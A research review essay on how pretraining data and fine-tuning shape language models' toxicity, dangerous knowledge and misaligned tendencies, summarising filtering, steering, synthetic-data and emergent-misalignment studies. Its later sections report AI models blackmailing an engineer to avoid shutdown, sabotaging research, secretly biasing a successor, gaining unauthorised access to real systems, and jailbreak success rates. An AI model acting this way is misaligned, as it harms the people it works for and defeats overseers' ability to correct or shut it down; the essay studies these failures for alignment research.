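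Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested the reasoning in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) by pretraining models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. They scored each document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 to 0.3. The strictest setting left 61% of C4, a large collection of web pages. Heavier filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, gave the best identification on every dataset.

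Strict filtering also lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%, though part of the drop may be due to the smaller amount of training text. In the Pile, another large collection, books contained the most profanity and sexual content but also scored highly for quality. Models trained without the books produced less toxic text but were also worse at identifying it.

### Entangled features

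Longpre and colleagues did not go on to detoxify their models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did, because they suspected that a model with little experience of toxicity would be harder to detoxify. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

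$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech. Steering the model 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect would be one unit.

They first studied this in a tiny transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream. Its training data came from three artificial processes, each producing four distinct sequences, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. At least one pair of features must therefore overlap by 0.43 or more, and the typical entanglement observed was about 0.8. When one process supplied much less data than the others, its features were more entangled than theirs. This difference shrank rapidly as the team increased that process's share of the data.

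By analogy, a model trained on filtered text might store toxicity in a direction that it mostly uses for more common features. The analogy is loose because the toy features were unrelated, whereas insults on the web tend to occur alongside slang, politics and quarrels, and more data would not necessarily separate them.

### Adding 4chan

For the main experiment, the team trained OLMo-1B models on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

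The base models became steadily better at classifying ToxiGen statements as the share of 4chan data rose. The team also trained a linear probe on every attention head of the 0% and 25% models. Average probe accuracy was higher in the 25% model, but only by about one percentage point (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). More of its heads reached high accuracy, which matters because the team's steering method changes only 30 selected heads. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the team counted about 6 toxic ones for the 0% model and 11 for the 25% model.

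Li and colleagues then tried to detoxify the models. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is a Perspective score from 0 to 100, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
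| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

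Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model, although the difference was small with supervised fine-tuning. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

The clean model's untreated score also suggests that a model can write what it hasn't read. It scored 41.4 on ToxiGen even though its training data included no 4chan text. C4 is not perfectly clean, and a hateful sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words.

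### Does entanglement explain the reversal?

Comparing the models at equal steering strength favors the 4chan model, because steering damaged it more. Strong steering raised its perplexity from about 14 to 25, and the clean model's from about 13 to 18. Comparing them at similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 from strong steering of the clean one. At these settings, the 4chan model's output was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3).

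The extra damage doesn't fit the theory well. If 4chan data had made toxicity less entangled, steering along its direction should have disturbed other abilities less. Perhaps the same nominal strength moves activations further in one model than in the other. But Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in OLMo, so the link from the toy model to OLMo rests on probe accuracy. Beyond 10% 4chan data, recognition kept improving while steering worked less well, so better recognition can't be the whole explanation.

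The DPO result is more convincing, because the two models ended up with almost the same loss. But the preference data came from UltraFeedback, a general collection, and training on it hardly changed the clean model. DPO more than halved toxicity in GPT-2 when each preference pair contrasted toxic text with non-toxic text. With pairs like those, the clean OLMo might have matched the other model.

Besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan consists of short, informal replies, often about politics. The models trained on 4chan were also trained on more text overall. Training another model on C4 plus the same amount of harmless forum posts would show how much of the benefit comes from the toxicity.

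Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks. Under strong steering, 38.5% of 200 attempts succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. The difference of 15 prompts could be chance, and the steering had badly damaged the 4chan model's fluency.

Toxic output can also be greatly reduced without adding toxic text to the training data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which training tokens contribute to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reports up to ten times less toxicity than in an untreated model, and up to three times less than with methods such as DPO.

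### Deep Ignorance

Filtering seems to work much better when the target is specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They tested the models with fairly harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

A blocklist first flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. The strong version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of pretraining documents. In the weak version, a classifier screened the flagged documents during the last phase of training and kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

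Many of the standard test questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. General knowledge barely changed, with MMLU scores of 45.7% and 44.7% respectively.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects, but did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is what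 we would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

But filtered models can still use information supplied to them, and they did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination of them was effective against fine-tuning together with a supplied passage.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

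Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further by training models to be bad at a subject while they were still learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text. In simplified form:

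$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\text{medical text})$$

Ordinary training subtracts the gradient of the loss $\ell$ from the weights $\theta$ to make text more predictable. This update adds the gradient instead, so medical text becomes less predictable. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression.

To measure resistance, they counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

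| Model size | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | RMU after pretraining | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. Predictions of general text got only slightly worse, but the model did worse on biology questions than the one with filtering alone. Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain that model.

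The filtering column seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. In that study, 300 million tokens of further training did not undo the filtering, while here about 100,000 were enough. The difference is probably due to the test. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and common terms, but exam questions require specific facts. Filtering can therefore look less durable in a study that measures prediction.

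DETER also complicates the relearning test, whose baseline is a model that never processed the material. The DETER model had processed medical documents that the filtered model had not, yet it learned the subject much more slowly. Slow relearning can therefore result from training that made a subject hard to learn, even when the model has processed text about it.

### Knowledge and disposition

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for biology but had disappointed for toxicity. Specialised knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that misses those documents can't work it out. A propensity, such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise information, so a model can pick it up from a few examples. The model may also need to see some bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

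They tested the second half of this claim on two models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Both had 1.7 billion parameters and the same kind of instruction tuning, but one was pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was considerably easier to corrupt with examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

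This agrees with the explanation, but the biology and compliance experiments differ in more than the type of behaviour. The compliance models were a quarter of the size, and a different team designed their filter. A language model graded their answers, whereas the biology test used multiple-choice questions. A better comparison would use one filtered model and score its willingness to answer separately from the accuracy of its answers. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, fine-tuning should quickly make the model willing to answer again, but its answers should still be wrong. Orgad and colleagues saw something similar when they retrained their pruned models, which gave some answers that had the form of harmful instructions but no usable content.

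In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data token by token, which spares the harmless parts of a document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the figure was about a 30th. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered baseline did, which suggests that not every kind of filtering makes a model harder to control.

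A model can learn to decline questions about a subject without knowing the subject in detail. But medical questions are easy to recognise by their vocabulary. Recognising a veiled insult takes more understanding, and Longpre and colleagues found that filtering had weakened that ability.

Toxicity, too, involves both knowledge and propensity. A model needs no special information to express contempt, but it would have trouble using a coded slur from an obscure forum if the slur never appeared in its training data. Filtering might therefore durably remove such slurs from a model's output without removing the contempt.

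### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues wanted to keep information about harm without presenting it as something to imitate. They gave web documents a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5, and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones to add context. For example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into short educational texts on the ethics involved.

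After ordinary safety fine-tuning, all their models refused nearly every harmful request. The models differed once the team fine-tuned them further on school maths, which weakens refusals. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten documents | 33.6% |
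| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Keeping only the safest text slightly increased harmful output. Rewriting text and adding refusals and moral lessons reduced it, but these steps were added in a fixed order, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each. Refusal dialogues also teach the tested behaviour directly, so their effect is weak evidence about whether exposure to harmful text is useful in itself.

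The tags are special tokens scattered through harmful passages. During generation, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with a tag. Part of the last improvement therefore comes from a filter based on the model's own learned representation of harm. When the team introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, the models still answered about 30% of harmful requests.

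Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, tested timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60% of it, and trained another model only on safe text. The base model trained only on safe text was again the least safe. With ordinary sampling, introducing the interventions after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest base models.

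Probing the models gave a different ranking. Harmful and safe text were easiest to separate when the interventions began at the start of pretraining, especially with tags, which train the model to label harmful text. As with 4chan, the model that separated them most clearly did not behave best. Clear separation did help when the search procedure used it to choose among continuations.

### Text about how AI systems behave

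Pretraining text also describes AI systems, often as machines that deceive or rebel. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up expectations about their own behavior from these descriptions. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, told each that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the current model's goals.

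About 1% of the training text for two of the models was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly or well in situations like those in the first set of questions. No synthetic documents covered situations like those in the second set.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
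| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced a propensity in this study, as it reduced toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' study. This is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' claim, which is about resistance to attack. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to the second set. Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so the model still trains on descriptions of bad behaviour, together with explanations of what is wrong with it.

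All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model with extra bad examples did better than the unfiltered one, although it had done worse on the first set before this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has seen it often, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity.

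Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The fine-tuning data dealt mainly with toxicity and misuse rather than deception or the pursuit of power, which may be why it changed some of these choices so little. Adding the good examples in a short extra stage after pretraining left 15.2% harmful choices after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout, so developers could try the method on a base model they already have.

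## Whether training teaches norms that carry over to new situations

Tice and colleagues pretrained models on examples of well-behaved AI systems, and these models also made better choices in situations that no example covered. Either a learned norm or a general habit of picking the more cautious option would explain this result. To distinguish between the two, researchers need evidence about why a model behaves well, not just how often.

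### What would count as evidence

Suppose developers train a model not to write bullying messages. If it has learned a norm against bullying, it should also decline to bully people in settings the training didn't cover, such as a long task in which it manages a company's email.

A model's decisions should also depend on morally relevant details, not on wording. A request for a message that humiliates a classmate is equally bad whether the message uses swear words or polite contempt, but a teacher who pastes in the same message and asks why it hurts deserves an answer. In 2026, Haas and colleagues drew a similar distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

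Finally, the model should contain a representation that broadly affects its conduct. Weakening it should make the model more likely to bully, blackmail and defraud people, whereas weakening GPT-2's toxicity direction mainly affects its use of crude words.

None of this evidence is enough on its own. A model with a general tendency to refuse would also pass the first test, and a steering vector that only garbles the text will also change the model's behavior broadly.

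### Moral judgement inside the model

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues looked for moral judgement in the activations of a version of BERT. They used the model to turn short phrases about actions into vectors, then found the direction along which the vectors varied most. Positions along this "moral direction" roughly matched people's ratings of what one should and shouldn't do, although nobody had trained the model to make such ratings. The direction may partly measure how pleasant the words are, since most phrases for bad actions contain unpleasant words.

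The team also used the direction to reduce toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, by scoring GPT-2's candidate words and discarding those with low scores. The scores came from BERT, so the direction worked as an external filter on GPT-2's text. The experiment is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 used a moral standard of its own.

More recent work tests whether a model's own judgement affects its conduct. Steering a model along Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction causes it to refuse, which is closer to how a norm would work, though refusal does not seem to depend on the harm signal in every model. These experiments also mostly concern single requests from a user, so they don't show what a model will do when it is pursuing a goal of its own and nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

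### Training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied that kind of situation in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests, called honeypots, are fictional scenarios in which a model works as an agent with a strong goal and has the chance to reach it unethically. In one, the model learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail him. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

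The team mostly fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test. Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of the time across the three honeypots.

The team tried training the model on scenarios nearly identical to those in the test. They generated tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant acted correctly. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehavior on the test only to 15%.

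They then changed how the assistant in the examples explained itself. They generated the transcripts with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and deleted these instructions before training. In the resulting answers, the assistant more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the bait. Training on the best version cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data brought it to about 1%.

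In a third kind of data, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to shut off without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, discusses an earlier automated response that cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it. No example required the model to use tools or act on its own.

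| Fine-tuning data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-copies, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning, more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |
| The same advice, without the final rewriting | | 19% |

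Training on the advice worked as well as training on the near-copies, with about 1/28 of the data. In the final step of preparing the data, a fresh copy of Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's guidelines and rewrote it to fit them better. The last row shows that the training hardly worked without this step.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for an action can be more effective than demonstrating the action. The ablation supports a slightly less specific claim, because the rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways, including their accuracy, tone and consistency. Rewriting the same answers for clarity alone, without the guidelines, would help separate these effects.

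The advice data also has some similarity to the test. To generate it, the team gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action in its own interests, and asked for relevant principles. Many users in the data could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or getting around oversight, as the model can in a honeypot. So the model had been trained to apply the relevant principle, but only when advising others. It still had to apply the principle to its own actions, which many people find difficult.

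#### Separate audits

Training on near-copies and training on advice both lowered the honeypot rate to around 1%, so that rate can't be used to tell which generalised better. The team therefore also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misconduct. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best in the overall category for misaligned behaviour. Training on near-copies did not reduce misconduct on the held-out audit measures.

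Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did train on near-copies of the test, had a blackmail rate close to zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence. Developers who train on near-copies risk making the test unreliable as a warning sign while much of the misbehavior remains.

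#### Changes in the reasoning

Before the training, the model could recognise what it was doing. In one transcript it wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and decided that its goal mattered more. After training on advice, it considered five options, noted that the company's leadership had approved the shutdown, and accepted the decision.

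So in the earlier failure, the model had the relevant concept but gave it too little weight, much like the chat models that represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. The later transcript also mentions facts that bear on the decision, such as who authorised the shutdown. A more precise test of moral competence would change one of those facts at a time. For example, if a rogue employee were deleting the system against the company's wishes, reporting him would be reasonable, but blackmail would still be wrong.

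A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what caused its decision, especially after training on text full of ethical reasoning. The model could have learned to write such reasoning and, separately, to refuse when tempted to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanisms behind several of their findings, and their evidence is almost entirely behavioural.

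### Training on a description of good character

Besides using advice to teach principles through cases, Kutasov and colleagues tried to teach them directly. They drew on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its models and is the company's final authority on Claude's character. They had a model write blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other documents discussing the constitution, along with stories about AI systems that live up to it. They then trained base models on this material as if it were ordinary pretraining text and added a short round of general chat training.

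Training on one corpus of over 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Another, with more emphasis on stories, cut it from 65% to 19%. These rates can't be compared directly with Sonnet 4's 22%, because these models had received only light chat training and started with much higher blackmail rates.

Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They narrated a character's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced unethical choices by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team wrote characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries and stay calm under criticism. However, it says that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work equally well.

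A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. The team found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, but this is weak evidence that knowing the document guides behavior. The models differed in how much and what kind of text they had trained on, and more training could improve both recall and behavior.

The team put four versions of a Haiku-sized model, three of them already trained on the constitution, through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that started with an advantage kept it. In a separate experiment, adding descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat-based safety training made performance on the honeypots improve slightly but significantly faster.

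#### Dependence on the name Claude

Another of the team's results fits poorly with the idea of a general norm. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the team gave it a different name than when they called it Claude, even though an agent's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

After constitutional training, models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. It suggests that the models had learned a lot about how a character called Claude behaves without fully taking the description to be about themselves.

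The name experiment tested Sonnet 4 before the new training. Repeating it on the model trained with advice would take few resources and would show whether learning the reasons for good conduct makes that conduct depend less on the name.

### Lindsey's assessment

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

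This can be reconciled with Kutasov and colleagues' results. They too found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly. Some data did much better on particular tests, but most training efforts could still fall short. Lindsey's team also investigates cases in which models have misbehaved, so it sees many of the failures.

Some of those failures happened outside fictional scenarios. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents from cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

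That second fault closely resembles what the honeypots measure. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied their techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 presumably had some version of this training. It still did not reliably apply it when the task itself was hacking. We can't tell from the incidents how often such failures occur or how the same models would have behaved without the training.

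Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which may make visible reasoning less useful as evidence. If more of the decision happens internally, a well-argued ethical passage will reveal less about why the model acted as it did.

Evidence from small open models is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests cover new forms of failures that the training already targeted, so they don't show that the models learned a norm, which would also have to help with failures that nobody had targeted.

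### Bad behaviour that spreads

Harmful behaviour learned from one kind of task can carry over to very different situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

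As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on insecure code that the user had openly requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly malicious. The code was much the same in both cases, so whether malicious behavior spread beyond coding depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

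The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o with no safety training, so it does not depend on breaking a learned habit of refusal. It also appeared when the team trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the team infers that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

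#### The toxic persona

To find that representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. For each feature $j$, they measured how much its average activation on a set of test prompts rose after the bad training:

$$\Delta_j=\bar a_j^{\,\text{after}}-\bar a_j^{\,\text{before}}$$

The researchers took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered with each one, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features had especially strong effects. Adding any of them to the original GPT-4o's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the misaligned models' activations reduced the misalignment.

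The most effective of the ten features, which the team calls the toxic persona, responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in the pretraining text and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play such a character. Under its influence, GPT-4o answers like a comically evil villain. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction. The written reasoning of some of the misaligned models included a named role, such as a "bad boy" persona.

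The toxic persona feature was more active in every misaligned model, and its activity distinguished all of them from the aligned ones. It also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though those models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Measuring it could therefore warn developers of problems that ordinary testing would miss.

Restoring the misaligned GPT-4o's good behaviour was almost as easy as removing it. After 35 steps of training on secure code, the model gave bad answers in only 0.1% of cases. After the same amount of training on correct health advice, the rate was 0.5%, although this version was more likely to keep writing insecure code. As in a relearning test, such fast recovery suggests that the bad training had suppressed the model's usual character without destroying it.

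Later studies looked for the origins of these features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The team searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The harmful fine-tuning also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compares them with random directions as a control. This is better evidence that the directions cause misalignment than finding them in a model that is already misaligned.

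### Weights that let misconduct spread

Orgad and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment depends on the same weights as harmful answers. They adapted their pruning method to find the weights that support bad answers in one narrow subject (medicine, extreme sports or risky investments). They then removed those weights from a model that was not misaligned before fine-tuning it on bad advice. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning.

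Pruning reduced the spread of harmful behavior beyond the training subject in all three models and for all three subjects. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one model trained on bad medical advice told her to consider stealing from him, while the pruned version suggested couples therapy. Removing weights chosen for one subject often protected a model trained on another, but removing random weights of similar size did not.

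The pruned models still learned to give bad advice in the narrow subject as thoroughly as the unpruned ones. Orgad and colleagues had therefore interfered only with its spread beyond that subject. The pruning sometimes damaged other abilities. For example, removing the weights chosen for extreme sports noticeably lowered the coding performance of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Removing the weights behind harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. A model can therefore lose much of its ability to answer harmful requests and still become misaligned after training on bad investment advice. This is evidence against the idea that both kinds of behaviour depend on a single internal standard or a single mechanism for producing harm.

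In these models, helping someone else do harm and proposing harm unprompted depend largely on different weights, even though both look to people like failures of the same norm. A refusal rate is therefore limited evidence of whether a model will propose harm unprompted.

### A norm or a character

The toxic persona meets one of the criteria for a norm surprisingly well, since altering it changes the model's behavior on many subjects. But a norm against cruelty would apply to any speaker, while the persona represents one type of speaker, with a set of traits that tend to occur together in text. Some of those traits have nothing to do with morality.

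The other features support this reading. Each feature resembles a familiar kind of character with its own vices. Steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with the feature for sarcasm and satire did produce falsehoods. Models trained on different subjects also misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the profile of any single feature. If the features encoded approval and disapproval, we would expect one of them to have a more uniform effect on everything people disapprove of.

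A model could nevertheless store its norms as part of a character. Betley and colleagues' control fits this well, because a sensible way to generalise from the examples is to infer what sort of assistant would secretly write insecure code. Anthropic's stories also fit, since they improved conduct by describing an admirable character in situations unrelated to the test. On this account, good and bad training strengthen different characters, and the model's standards depend on which character is active. This would also explain the effect of Claude's name, since a different name makes a different character more likely.

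*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that training on harmful data damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. To distinguish this from a shift towards harmful characters, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve how it answers questionnaires in many different roles. If the assistant still turned malicious, the shift would be enough to explain the effect.

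Fiction can also be used to test whether a norm carries over, without access to the model's weights. A novelist might ask a model to write a villain's threats, then ask the villain, within the story, for a working plan to hack a real company. A model that has learned the norm should be able to write convincing threats and still leave out the plan, while a model that is restrained only in its usual character might include it.

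### Is consistent behaviour enough?

One could object that these standards are too strict. We attribute norms to people because they behave consistently, respond to reasons and correct themselves when they fall short, without first checking whether their brains store a rule, a role model or a set of habits. If a model reliably declines to bully or blackmail across a wide range of situations, and changes its decision when the morally relevant facts change, it has a norm in the sense that matters to people who depend on it. Whether it understands or cares about the norm is a separate question.

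Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI systems with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Similarly, a model's norms could work like human ones despite having a very different basis.

I find this reply persuasive as a definition, but it doesn't make the evidence easier to get. Consistency has to cover situations where following a standard and imitating it would produce different behaviour, and testers can try only a finite number of them. Training on near-copies produced excellent consistency on the honeypots but little improvement in the audits. Even if the mechanism is no part of what a norm is, knowing it helps researchers guess where consistent behaviour will break down. If a model behaves well because it is playing a particular character, for instance, they should test prompts that introduce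 a different one.

The functional view also affects how much different failures count against the claim that a model has learned a standard. Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can replace a model's standards. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and a standard can be real without surviving that, just as a person's values can be real even if a brain injury would change them. Failures that need only a prompt are stronger evidence against the claim. Sonnet 4 had the same weights whether or not a scenario called it Claude, so by a functional test its standard against sabotage was only as good as its behavior when the scenario used other names.
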